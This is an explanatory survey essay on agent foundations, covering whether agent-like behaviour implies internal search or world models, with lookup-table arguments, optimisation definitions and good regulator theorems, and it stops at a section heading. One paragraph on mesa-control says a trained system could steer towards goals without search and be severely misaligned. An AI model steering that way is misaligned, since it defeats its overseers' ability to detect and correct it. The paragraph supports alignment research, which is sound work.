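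itaibn0 made a comparison with chess, where Elo ratings measure playing strength. A player rated about 300 points higher than another can beat them systematically, but itaibn0 considered this a marginal difference on a scale that runs from having no strategy to perfect play. If the environment produces beings rated 2000 and the controller is rated 2300, the control problem has added only 300 points to what the environment supplied. itaibn0 concluded that such a problem "need not be an efficient way of specifying intelligence", which counts against Flint's idea of defining AI by its influence.

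The margin would have to be bigger than the example suggests. Under the standard Elo formula, a 300-point advantage gives an expected score of about 85%. To win 99% of the time against a single rival, matching the success rate in Flint's main text, the controller would need an advantage of about 800 points, and more if it had to beat several rivals. Even 800 is well below 2000, so the comparison still broadly holds.

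itaibn0 also suggested that the controller might be *less* intelligent than the beings it defeats. Its designer could have solved hard military problems beforehand and stored the answers. One particular arrangement of gliders might be especially good at breaking through a defensive barrier, and the only way to find it might be a brute-force search, trying arrangement after arrangement. A controller that started with this arrangement in memory would have a decisive advantage without being any better at other tasks.

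Flint asked why the loser should be called more intelligent if the other side reliably outcompetes it. itaibn0 answered that winning at force or manipulation is a narrow ability, and that the winner might be worse at most other things. This is a fair use of the word "intelligent", but the reply does not address the fact that the stored weapon works against the barriers its designer expected. Intelligent opponents that survived the first attack could change their defences, and the controller would then need another stored answer or a way to find one.

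## The view that a search must have happened somewhere, if not inside

Flint and itaibn0 disagreed about whether a pattern that controls a Life grid has to be intelligent, but both had in mind a pattern that somebody had carefully designed. In 2019, two years before their exchange, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history (which would include any designer), or in "the process that brought your attention to the program". Agent-like architecture would be something like a world model, a goal, and a search for an output that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

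A giant *lookup table*, which lists a ready-made action for every possible input, could copy any agent's behaviour without a world model or a search. Garrabrant did not accept it as a direct counterexample, because the only way to produce such a table might be to use something agent-like to find the right entries. A short program could avoid that step by printing every possible table, including all the agent-like ones, but picking out an agent-like table might also take an agent.

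Garrabrant compared the hoped-for theorem to the claim that correlation does imply causation. When two things correlate, neither has to cause the other, but there is usually a causal explanation somewhere, such as a common cause or the way somebody selected the data. Garrabrant also called the question badly specified, and mostly doubted that anyone could define its terms in a way that made the conjecture both true and useful.

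### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) used a lookup table to attack the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block imagined a judge who converses with a machine by teletype for an hour. People can type only finitely many conversations in that time, so a very large team could in principle list every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.

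The machine keeps this list on tape. When the judge types a sentence A, it finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. A more compact version stores a tree, in which each remark the judge might make leads to one prepared reply, and each reply branches into the judge's possible next remarks. Block calls the two versions a "string-searcher" and a "tree-searcher", but neither does internal search, because they only look for a matching entry and never compare replies to see which is better.

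According to Block, the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and any intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun. But Block thought that a machine with its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even though people designed it.

A two-way radio also gives sensible replies that somebody else thought of. But Block points out that the person at the other end of the radio has to hear the question, whereas the programmers finished their work before the judge typed anything. Likewise, a search in a system's causal history is over before the system starts interacting with its surroundings.

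The obvious objection is size, since Block's rough estimate came to 10^1500 conversations. Block replied that the machine only had to be logically possible to refute a claim about the concept of intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published response, objects that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. Garrabrant's conjecture does not depend on who is right about the word "intelligence". The machine is relevant to the conjecture because it holds a conversation without searching, after its programmers did a great deal of searching in advance.

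### Where the table came from

Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, considered a giant lookup table ("GLUT") that reproduces all of a human brain's responses, and asked whether a body controlled by it would be a "zombie", a being that behaves exactly like a human without being conscious. He then asked where the table came from. Almost every table of that size would produce gibberish, so one that writes philosophy papers is extremely unlikely to arise by chance and needs an explanation.

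Somebody may have computed the table's entries from a specification of a human brain. The table would then be like a mobile phone, which produces talk about consciousness because a conscious person is on the line. Or somebody may have filled a bin with all possible tables and picked one that matched a human. In that case, Yudkowsky argued, whatever recognised the right table was probably conscious. If a philosopher insists that the table was picked by pure luck, Yudkowsky's answer was that the improbability comes from the philosopher's choice to discuss that table out of all the possible ones.

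Garrabrant's conjecture traces search much as Yudkowsky traced consciousness. But although an improbable table must get its information from somewhere, the source need not be a search. *GAZP vs. GLUT* also gives the example of a table with the products of all pairs of numbers from 1 to 100. A random table would almost never get all 10,000 entries right, so the correct one needs an explanation, but the explanation may be a program that multiplied each pair without comparing any candidates. To reach Garrabrant's conclusion, one also has to show that agent-like behaviour, unlike multiplication, is too hard to work out directly.

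If that is so, the conjecture reconciles much of what Flint and itaibn0 said. The *outer intelligence* that itaibn0 thought a Life pattern might need would be a search in its causal history. In itaibn0's example of the stored glider weapon, the designer has done the searching so that the pattern does not have to. Flint would also be right to think that intelligence must come in somewhere. But Flint's AI hypothesis is about the pattern itself, and a pattern that met Garrabrant's condition only through its designer would count against it, at least if "AI-like" cognition has to include search. The remaining disagreement is whether the search can finish before step zero, which depends on how much the designer can anticipate of what the pattern will encounter.

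### Whether evolution counts as a search

Many stored strategies have no designer. One commenter asked Garrabrant about the *Sphex* wasp, which always responds to the same stimulus in the same way, and suggested that it was either not an agent or part of a larger one that had searched by trying out ancestral wasps in their environments. Garrabrant wanted the definition of agent-like architecture to be broad enough to include evolution, but suggested that evolution might not get much beyond *Sphex*-like behaviour unless it produced an animal with an inner optimiser. This guess is easier to test than the conjecture, because a species with much more flexible behaviour and no internal search would refute it. Ant colonies are a possible example.

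Evolution generates variants and keeps some of them, so it fits Demski's description of a selection process. But it does not meet the 2019 definition of an optimiser, because it tests each variant by letting it live, without predicting anything, and has no explicit goal to score the results against.

The difference between having an internal search and lacking one can be gradual. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth (2022) considered a later version of the problem. He asked whether a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very likely contains a world model and a search process. In the comments, Flint imagined a computer that sends out simple robots every day, keeps the designs that collected the most of some resource, and builds more like them. It is hard to say where this computer's world model or planner is. To make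 it faster, engineers could train a program on video of the robots to predict how well a new design will do, and then search for designs with good predictions. The computer would then have an obvious world model and search, which the engineers added only for speed. Flint suspected that this structure was just one way to organise information for choosing actions, and that natural processes might use others.

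Garrabrant's conjecture is easier to defend when its terms are defined more broadly. The commenter who mentioned the wasp thought one could guarantee something like the conjecture if "world model" meant anything that carried information about the environment and "search" meant any process that yielded information about outcomes. Garrabrant asked whether this could feel more like a formal proof.

Another commenter used bacteria to make a similar point. This commenter called behaviour agent-like if it was more likely than chance to bring about a consequence that someone could specify in advance. Such behaviour requires some information about the surroundings and the effects of actions, a way to use that information to choose actions, and a tendency to carry them out. In a bacterium, evolution has already supplied the information and the result of the search. The commenter found all this "almost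 trivial" but was more sceptical about the word "architecture", which suggests distinct parts put in on purpose. The commenter asked what the architecture of a bacterium would be.

Asked whether a star would qualify, the commenter said no, because "stars shine" describes what a star does after the fact instead of naming a goal beforehand. But the commenter also noticed that every attempt to make the definition more specific made the conjecture more trivial. If evolution counts as search, the conjecture is plausible but does not distinguish a bacterium from a chess program. If evolution doesn't count, bacteria are a counterexample, provided one accepts their behaviour as agent-like.

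### Tables that arise by chance

Suppose a robot must make the right one of four moves at each of ten junctions in a maze. A random list of ten moves has a 1 in 4^10 chance, or about one in a million, of being correct. Somebody who prints a million random lists, tries them all and keeps one that works has carried out a search, but if the first list happens to work, nobody has searched for it.

The conjecture must therefore have exceptions. Yudkowsky accepted that a table drawn from the bin by pure chance would not be conscious, even if it wrote philosophy papers. Block likewise said in a footnote that a conversation machine produced by a "cosmic accident" would be as unintelligent as one that people had spent years writing, because its information processing would be just as elementary. A table's history can explain why its entries are good, but it does not change what the table does when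 it runs.

The clause about attention has content only if the person's choice explains the behaviour. Anyone who presents a counterexample has a world model and goals, and presumably went looking for one, so if the presence of such a person were enough, no counterexample could succeed. There is a rough limit to how much a choice can explain. Picking the best of a million candidates accounts for about 20 bits of luck, since 2^20 is about a million. That is enough for the list of ten moves, each of which takes two bits to specify. It would not explain a list of a thousand correct moves, which takes 2,000 bits, so if someone found such a list among a million random ones, the improbability would need another explanation.

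One commenter proposed a version that does not mention attention: "Every short proof of agentic behavior points out agentic architecture." A short proof that a chess program plays well could refer to the part that compares moves. For a giant table with no known origin, a proof might have to cover the entries one at a time, making it extremely long. This version does not depend on the observer, but it still requires a definition of agentic architecture.

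The Game of Life is a harder case for the attention clause. A large enough random grid contains every small pattern somewhere, although nobody searched for any of them. Most would go unnoticed unless somebody looked for them, but a pattern that spread across the grid would reach an observer who wasn't looking for it. The conjecture would then fail unless spreading and outlasting neighbouring patterns counted as a kind of search, and evolution raises the same question.

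Flint raised a related problem in the discussion of Wentworth's post. Suppose a programmer discovers a serious security flaw and sets a computer to wait 24 hours and then exploit the flaw to take over machines across the internet. The computer has no world model and makes no plans. Eigil Rischel answered that almost all of a computer's possible starting states contain no such program, and that the only way to make one likely is to include the programmer, who does have a world model. Flint replied that almost all arrangements of carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen atoms do not include a programmer either. The program is much simpler than a person, so it is more likely to form by chance.

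Flint is right about chance, but programs on real computers rarely come from random arrangements. People and AI systems already write software, so one of them almost certainly wrote the attack, and Rischel's answer works as an inference about our world. It is less convincing as a general law because it depends on programmers already existing, and explaining their existence leads back to evolution.

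### Making the conjecture provable

Wentworth and later researchers asked about the system itself, leaving out its causal history and the observer. *Agent structure problem*, a short statement by Dovetail, one of the groups working on this, states that "if a system has agent-like behavior, it probably has agent-like structure". This claim is stronger than Garrabrant's because a search by the system's designer no longer satisfies it.

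Wentworth uses "search" in an unusual sense, to mean a part of a system that accepts a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that scores well on it. Listing actions and evaluating their consequences is just one kind, which Wentworth calls "brute-force search". The part must also be largely separate from the rest of the system, with the goal as its only input and the plan as its only output, apart from random noise. Flint objected that a program could mix modelling and planning together. It could repeatedly sample some world models, weight each by how well it fits the evidence, and adjust its plan slightly in the direction each one recommends. Flint argued that this program would eventually reach the same plan as one with separate parts, though usually with more computation, and that nobody would find its overall picture of the world stored anywhere in memory.

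*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair et al., 2024) sets out what a theorem about agent structure would need. Its setting consists of an *environment* and a *policy*, which is anything that chooses actions, whether or not it is an agent. At each time step, the policy receives an observation from the environment, updates its memory and outputs an action, which changes the environment. Unlike a machine in Life, the policy cannot be damaged or rewritten by accident, so a theorem in this setting would not apply directly to Flint's grid.

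The policy has to perform well across a whole class of environments, and the class must be diverse. If it contained only mazes without loops, a wall-following rule would reach every exit without "any particularly interesting properties around agency". Performance by time *t* is a single number for the entire class, perhaps an average score with more weight on simpler environments. The researchers then keep the policies that score at least *r* and have a description no longer than *n*:

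```
POL(t, r, n) = { policies π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n }
```

The limit on length is meant to exclude lookup tables. A table needs a row for every possible sequence of observations, so even with one-bit observations it needs about a million rows for sequences of 20 steps and about a trillion for 40. A shorter policy with the same behaviour has to exploit some regularity, and the hope is that this forces it to have structure. But too tight a limit would exclude the agents as well.

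The last ingredient is a measure of agent structure, *struct*(π), which runs from 0 for something like a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent. With δ standing for how far a policy falls short of ideal performance, the desired theorem is that every remaining policy satisfies

```
struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)
```

where ε shrinks towards zero as the running time grows and the shortfall disappears. (The post's formula has δ going to infinity, which appears to be a slip, since a shortfall should go to zero.) Altair and colleagues say that this is not yet even a conjecture, because they have not defined most of the terms, including *struct*. They also allow that some policies might reach perfect performance with no agent structure at all.

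"Probably" can therefore mean different things. For Wentworth, it means that the probability of finding a world model and a search approaches 1 as systems get bigger or the pressure to perform increases. That would allow a few lucky exceptions. The inequality allows no exceptions among the remaining policies, but it guarantees only a degree of agent structure, which may be low for short runs or mediocre performance.

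Garrabrant had worried about Rice's theorem, a computer science result that no general procedure can tell from a program's code whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Wentworth would not accept a disproof based on the theorem, because real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs. A proof would need only one framework that plausibly fits the real world, whereas a disproof would have to rule out every such framework. This standard is reasonable for a research programme, but it makes the idea hard to refute, since supporters can answer a counterexample by adding a condition. Wentworth added one after posting, when a commenter noticed that the original statement had omitted the word "robustly".

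### What researchers have proved since

Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, strengthened the argument against lookup tables by pointing out that a table grows with the number of entries even under the most efficient encoding, so it eventually becomes longer than a program that computes the function. But ruling out tables does not establish that a system searches, because a short program can also be a formula or a wall-following rule. A commenter there asked whether a program that tries every possible output until one passes a test is more like computing or looking up. The reply was that a table differs in structure from the other methods because one can point to a row that explicitly contains the answer. The commenter's program is a plain example of internal search, and is neither purely computing nor purely looking up.

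*Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how much somebody could learn about an environment from seeing the best policy for it. For example, a policy that specifies one of four actions in each of 1,000 states can carry at most 2,000 bits of information, two for each state. The paper "makes no claims about the form or implementation" of the world model, so a lookup table could hold the information as well as a planner could. The result would not count as a solution under Wentworth's criteria, which exclude theorems that are only about behaviour.

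*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) goes further by proving that an agent with low average *regret*, the gap between its results and the best possible ones, must have an internal state that predicts the effects of actions. Earlier theorems had shown that an agent can act optimally by tracking its beliefs about the world, but not that it has to. The new result applies to structured families of tasks that themselves involve predicting what actions will do, so it is less surprising than it would be for arbitrary tasks.

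According to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), no agent can be uniformly reliable on all possible goals in complex environments. A theorem that assumed such reliability would therefore apply to no agent in those environments. The paper instead uses carefully designed tasks to certify that an agent has an accurate model of particular steps, such as opening a key door, without assuming that it models the other steps accurately.

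These results support the conjecture's claim about world models much more than its claim about search. An agent can predict what its actions will do and still choose them by a fixed rule, as Demski's guided missile may do.

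## The view that feedback is enough

Guided weapons served as examples of goal-directed machines long before Demski wrote about them. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) used a target-seeking torpedo to argue that purpose depends on *negative feedback*, in which the gap between a system's present state and its goal controls what it does next. They deliberately ignored internal structure and considered only inputs and outputs, so on their account a system can be purposeful whether or not anything has searched, inside it or beforehand. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow had tried during the war to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing a gap.

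Rosenblueth and his co-authors did not count a clock as purposeful because, although it runs in an orderly way and was made for a purpose, it moves towards no particular final state. They excluded guns too, since people can fire them at random. The torpedo qualifies because signals from the ship keep correcting its course. Their claim that all purposeful behaviour needs negative feedback is hard to reconcile with another of their examples. They classed a frog's strike at a fly as purposeful behaviour without feedback, because the strike is too fast for the frog's eyes to guide it. They seem to have meant that the frog needs a signal from the fly at some time, and gets it before it strikes.

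Feedback can also fail. A machine that chases a moving light may turn too far, overcorrect by a larger amount, and swing more and more widely until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to the tremor of patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake increasingly as they bring a glass of water to their lips.

Some feedback systems predict their target's movement. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. The cat does not have to compare several routes to do this. If the mouse runs in a straight line at a steady speed, a machine can solve an equation for the meeting point and head there.

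The maze robot that keeps a wall on its right is an odd case by this standard. It constantly uses the wall to correct its course, but it receives no signal from the exit.

### Wide basins and small targets

Flint's essay *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) defines an *optimising system* without requiring a signal from a goal. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called its *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way. A ball in a valley is an optimising system because it rolls to the bottom from any side, even if pushed on the way. Moving billiard balls are not, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. Nor is a satellite, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge.

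Another of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess *x*, works out the slope of (*x*² − 2)² at that point, moves *x* a little way downhill and repeats. If it moves by a tenth of the slope each time, a guess of 1 becomes 1.4, then about 1.42, and later guesses approach 1.414. If somebody overwrites the guess with 1.7 while the program is running, the next two values are about 1.09 and 1.45, and the program recovers, where most software would crash or give a wrong answer. But a new guess of −1 is outside the basin, and the program settles on −1.414 instead.

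This program tries one candidate after another, so it can reasonably be called a search. The ball only rolls, but both are optimising systems. Flint looked at the whole system, without assuming that one part optimises another. A tree has no such division. If someone cuts it down at the base, it may grow a new trunk, but nobody can point to a part that works out how.

Flint suggested several ways to compare optimising systems. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. A robot that pushes the ball downhill makes the valley more robust, because it can lift the ball over a barrier. *Retargetability* is how easily a tiny physical change gives the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot push the ball uphill. No tiny change to a ball makes it roll to a different place, and someone would have to edit the DNA in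 all of a tree's cells to give it leaves of a new shape.

### An eater and a block

Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, turned robustness and retargetability into definitions for Life. They call the would-be agent a pattern *p* and the rest of the grid a context *c*, and write *c*(*p*) for the grid that results from placing *p* in *c*. Placing a pattern also clears a border one cell wide around it. If *P* is a set of target states and *C* a set of contexts, then

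```
p is robust for P within C if, for every c in C,
the run that starts from c(p) reaches a state in P
```

A pattern looks more like an optimising system the larger *C* is and the smaller *P* is.

An eater is a small stable pattern that can absorb a glider and then return to its shape. Let *C* contain every grid with only an eater and one glider heading towards it, at any distance, along the diagonal on which the eater can absorb it. Let *P* contain only the grid with the eater alone. In every case the eater absorbs the glider and recovers, so many starting grids lead to the single grid in *P*. A glider arriving on another diagonal may wreck the eater.

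For a block, the square of four on cells, let *C* contain arrangements of other stable objects that do not disturb it. Nothing ever changes, so each context leads to its own final grid and there are as many endings as beginnings. The block can repair one sort of damage. If somebody switches off one of its cells, that cell has exactly three on neighbours and comes back at the next step. But one extra cell beside it is fatal:

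```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
....      .O..      .O..      .O..      ....
OOO.      O.O.      O.O.      .O..      ....
OO..      O.O.      ....      ....      ....
```

The extra cell, at the right of the three-cell row, gives two of the block's cells a fourth neighbour. They switch off, and within four steps everything has gone. (Under Krakovna and Kumar's definitions, a disturbance like this has to come from something already on the grid, such as an approaching glider, since they do not let anyone reach in during the run.)

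They therefore count the eater as an optimising system, but not the block, which is comparable to a bottle cap. They also imagine a "mobile eater" that would travel and consume other patterns. If someone could build one that also left a chosen picture behind, feedback alone would answer Flint's control question.

At first they counted the empty board as an optimising system too, because it recovers when somebody adds a few isolated live cells, which die at once. They withdrew the example when they realised that isolated cells also die in the empty space around any finite pattern, so the same criterion would make every finite pattern an optimising system. A commenter thought the original criterion was acceptable and compared it to a universe in which two distant planets are about to collide. That universe reliably reaches a state in which the planets have crashed, whatever people do on Earth.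 The commenter suggested treating causally separate regions as separate optimising systems, so that the death of distant cells would not count as optimisation by the eater.

Krakovna and Kumar call a pattern retargetable if, for each goal in a set of possible goals, a slightly changed version of the pattern robustly achieves that goal within the same set of contexts. A glider gun meets this definition for four goals, one for each quarter of the board, because turning the gun sends its gliders into a different quarter. A Turing machine meets it for a much larger set, since new input on its tape produces new output. Krakovna and Kumar suspected that retargetability may conflict with robustness. If a small change gives a pattern a new goal, a stray glider might make that change.

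Flint's problem requires a controller that can draw any simple shape, which means the controller must be retargetable. A machine that draws from a formula in its memory would meet this requirement without searching. Krakovna and Kumar left open whether some class of contexts is so varied that only patterns with something like perception can be robust in it. A theorem showing that such a class exists would support part of the AI hypothesis, but it would need a way to measure the sizes of *C* and *P*, and they had not settled on one.

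### One run or many tries

Demski's *Selection vs Control* criticises the 2019 definition of an optimiser for excluding controllers. The definition sensibly excludes bottle caps, but it also excludes plants, which Demski describes as very complex thermostats that achieve complicated goals with no target written down inside them. Demski thought systems start to look like agents somewhere between a thermostat and a chess program, before explicit search appears.

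*Control vs Selection*, a later essay on the same distinction, contrasts a heat-seeking missile with a device that can teleport its user to any point in space and back. The user can visit a thousand places and keep the best, but the missile has only one flight. The user's success is also easier to judge, because anyone can compare the final choice with a random place from those visited. Judging the missile requires imagining flights that never happened and deciding which of them count as alternatives.

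The boundary between selection and control is harder to draw for a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Demski calls this control because every pull wins or loses real money, although it resembles selection in that the gambler can try any machine at any time and past pulls do not change the odds.

Selection and control can also combine differently than they do in a chess program. Neural-network training is a search that can produce a controller. A good search algorithm contains something like a controller, because testing a candidate takes computing time and the algorithm has to select which one to test next.

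In August 2020 Demski applied the distinction to trained systems in *Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control*. Training might produce a system that steers towards something without any search, rather than an inner optimiser. *Selection vs Control* had already noted that such a controller could be severely misaligned, though it would not plan a betrayal in advance. So if feedback is enough for strong goal-directed behaviour, finding no search inside a system is only partly reassuring.

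### Bottle caps and livers

Definitions based on outcomes risk counting too many things as optimisers. Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, argued this in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*. He criticised definitions under which a system optimises an objective if the objective scores much higher than it would if the system were missing or did something random. A bottle cap would then be an optimiser, because water stays in a bottle much better with the cap on. The bottle cap example was Demski's, and one could reply that a cap is too simple to count, so Filan added the human liver, which is complicated. Such a definition would imply that a liver optimises its owner's bank balance, since the owner would earn nothing without it, but nobody thinks that it does.

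Flint argued that the bottle cap fails the 2020 definition because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. If a drop gets out, nothing brings it back. In the liver case, Flint regarded the person and the surrounding economy as one optimising system, and thought that asking which organ does the optimising was a mistake, like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

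The reply about the bottle cap works, but the definition still admits other unwanted cases. One commenter pointed out that a metal bar with a hot end and a cold end reliably reaches an even temperature from a huge range of starting states. Another showed that any system can be made to look like a powerful optimiser by adding irrelevant variables to its description. Adding a thousand variables that reset to zero at every step makes the basin vastly larger without enlarging the target.

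The kind of definition Filan attacked can also leave out real optimisers. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a type of thought experiment that philosophers use to question whether people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. For example, suppose one robot plans a route and delivers a parcel while a second waits to deliver it if the first fails. The parcel would have arrived even without the first robot, so a definition based on what would happen in that robot's absence would not count it as optimising for delivery, even though it compared routes and picked one.

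Filan wanted a definition that someone could check by reading a system's code, because developers might otherwise deploy a program without realising that it contains an optimiser. Flint's definition cannot be checked that way. It covers systems that reliably bring about an outcome, and for someone worried about the outcome, that may matter more than how they do it. But it also puts rolling balls and cooling metal in the same category as engineers, though they differ in degree.

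### Whether a regulator must be a model

In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so a machine can behave intelligently by sensing and reacting, without storing a description of its surroundings. But good control may require such a description even if it doesn't seem to, in which case the view that feedback is enough would at least need qualifying.

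*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) appeared to prove the claim in its title. In the paper's setting, a regulator responds to a system in state *S* with an action *R*, and the outcome *Z* depends on both. A successful regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible by minimising the outcome's *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The theorem states that in the simplest regulators that achieve this minimum, the system's state completely determines the action.

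The proof idea is that random choices cannot help. Suppose a room is draughty half the time. When the air is still, the regulator always gets the room to 20 degrees. When there is a draught, one action gives 20 degrees and another gives 18, and the regulator tosses a coin. The room then reaches 20 degrees three-quarters of the time, and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.81 bits. If the regulator always chose the action that gives 20, the entropy would be zero. In general, when a regulator mixes actions with different outcomes, there is one it could always choose that would lower the entropy. Alternating between actions with the same outcome does no harm but adds needless complexity, so the simplest optimal regulator follows a rule with one action for each state. Conant and Ashby called this rule a model because it maps the system's states onto the regulator's actions.

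The paper's title claims much more than the theorem proves. It says "every" good regulator, but the theorem covers only the simplest of the best ones. The theorem also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. And the "model" may be almost empty, since a rule that gives the same action in every state satisfies the theorem if that action happens to be best. A thermostat that switches the heater on when the room is cold has a "model" in this sense, though it cannot predict anything. Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes that people have cited the original paper more than 1,700 times, although that paper makes misleading claims and never states clearly what it proves. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the main theorem correct but trivial.

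John Wentworth proposed a repair to the theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). The regulator first receives its information about the system and must store it in a limited memory. It later receives one of many possible goals, and then it acts. If the goals are varied enough that any difference in the probabilities of the system's states could matter for one of them, the smallest memory that allows the best action must hold the probability of each state given what the regulator observed.

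For example, a robot might see a map once and later be told which exit to use. If there is only one exit, it can memorise a route and forget everything else. If it could be told to use any of a thousand exits and avoid any corridor, it does best to remember the map. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* shows that the original result also holds when the outcome is partly random. Wentworth's condition does more to bring the theorem closer to its title, because under that condition a regulator does better by storing information that it may never use. He suggested that a bottleneck might similarly force a system to contain an inner optimiser, but the theorem is only about the model.

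### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proved a stronger result, that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned to predict its environment. By a world model they mean an estimate of the *transition probabilities*, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

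The argument assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, that the agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other, and that it sees the current state completely. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, and it can include alternatives. Its depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent is a fixed rule that takes a goal and the history so far and gives an action. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. The assumptions don't specify how the agent works internally.

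In the proof, an observer learns the probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pushing a certain door opens it 70% of the time, and the observer wants to find this number. The observer gives the agent the goal of returning to the door and pushing it 100 times, with either at most *r* successes or more than *r*. The agent's actions reveal which alternative it is pursuing. When *r* is 20, an ideal agent bets on more than 20 successes. As the observer raises *r*, the agent keeps betting on "more" until *r* reaches 70, where "at most 70" becomes the better bet. From what the agent would do at each value of *r*, the observer can infer that the probability is about 70%, without seeing the door.

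A less than ideal agent may switch too early or too late, but its failure rate limits how far off it can be. If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* the estimate, then

```
|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

For the door, with goals up to depth 100 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.07. At depth 1,000 it falls to about 0.02. Greater depth can make up for a lack of skill. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, on goals up to depth 1,000, gives about the same bound as the skilled agent at depth 100. The bound is less informative for rare events. If the door opens once in a thousand pushes, the bound at depth 100 is nearly five times that probability, so the agent might have almost no information about the event and still meet the assumptions.

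Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on longer and longer records of random behaviour. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the average error in the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as the theorem would suggest, even though every agent failed completely on some goals and so broke the theorem's assumptions.

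Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models does not cover agents that look only one step ahead. If the goal is to have a door open immediately after one action, an agent only has to know that pushing works better than pulling. It would push whether pushing worked 90% of the time and pulling 10%, or pushing 2% and pulling 1%. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal any useful limit on a transition probability. Most simple feedback rules also look no further than one step ahead. A thermostat responds to the present temperature and does not plan for the next hour, so the theorem gives no reason to think that it contains a world model.

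The original proof required the agent to observe its whole environment, which Richens and colleagues listed as a limitation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes that requirement. It also shows that the agent can be less general than the first theorem required, because the new proof needs only goals made up of two different subgoals, though still in sequences up to depth *n*.

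### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) wanted a theorem that covered these agents too, so in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* they changed what it means to have a model. This let them keep the 1970 title's claim about every good regulator.

The theorem concerns an agent, an environment and a *good set* of their combined states, which somebody wants the system to stay in. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty collection of combined states lies inside the good set and the system never leaves that collection once in it. Success is guaranteed only if the system starts in such a collection. According to the theorem, an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, updating them consistently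 in response to what it senses, and acting so that, by those beliefs, its goal remains satisfied.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on below 20 degrees and off at 20 or above. If the room starts at 19 with the heater on, the system alternates for ever between "on, 19" and "off, 20". An observer can list the temperatures that go with each state of the thermostat and call them its beliefs. The thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 degrees when it is on and at 20 when it is off. These beliefs update correctly because the system never leaves those two pairs of states. In a larger example, a thermostat state might go with many temperatures, and the belief would be that the room is at one of them.

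The same reasoning applies to a doorstop, which has only one state. Its "belief" that the door is in the acceptable range never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call the model trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, and place most systems of interest between the two. They do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is, and without one the theorem cannot show that a system must represent much about the world. They also say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent, and that another observer could attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat.

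*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) applies the new theorem to observers inside a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two points. It uses this theorem because Conant and Ashby's assumptions do not fit agents that have memory and see only part of their surroundings. It likewise treats the "model" as an outside observer's interpretation, not something the agent has to store.

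A feedback system may therefore need a model if it has to handle many long-range goals, but having a model doesn't mean that it searches. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem would also apply to a lookup table with a row for every goal and history. An observer could test the table with the same bets about the door and infer the same 70%, although the table never compares two options. Even a system that does use its model may only solve an equation, like the machine that chases the mouse, instead of searching.

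## What has been built and tried in cellular automata

Whether a stored strategy could take over a Life grid is partly an engineering question, and Life enthusiasts have worked on it for decades. Their machines can build elaborate structures in empty space, where the designer knows the state of every cell. They have made much less progress in dealing with random debris.

### A recipe, an elbow and a target

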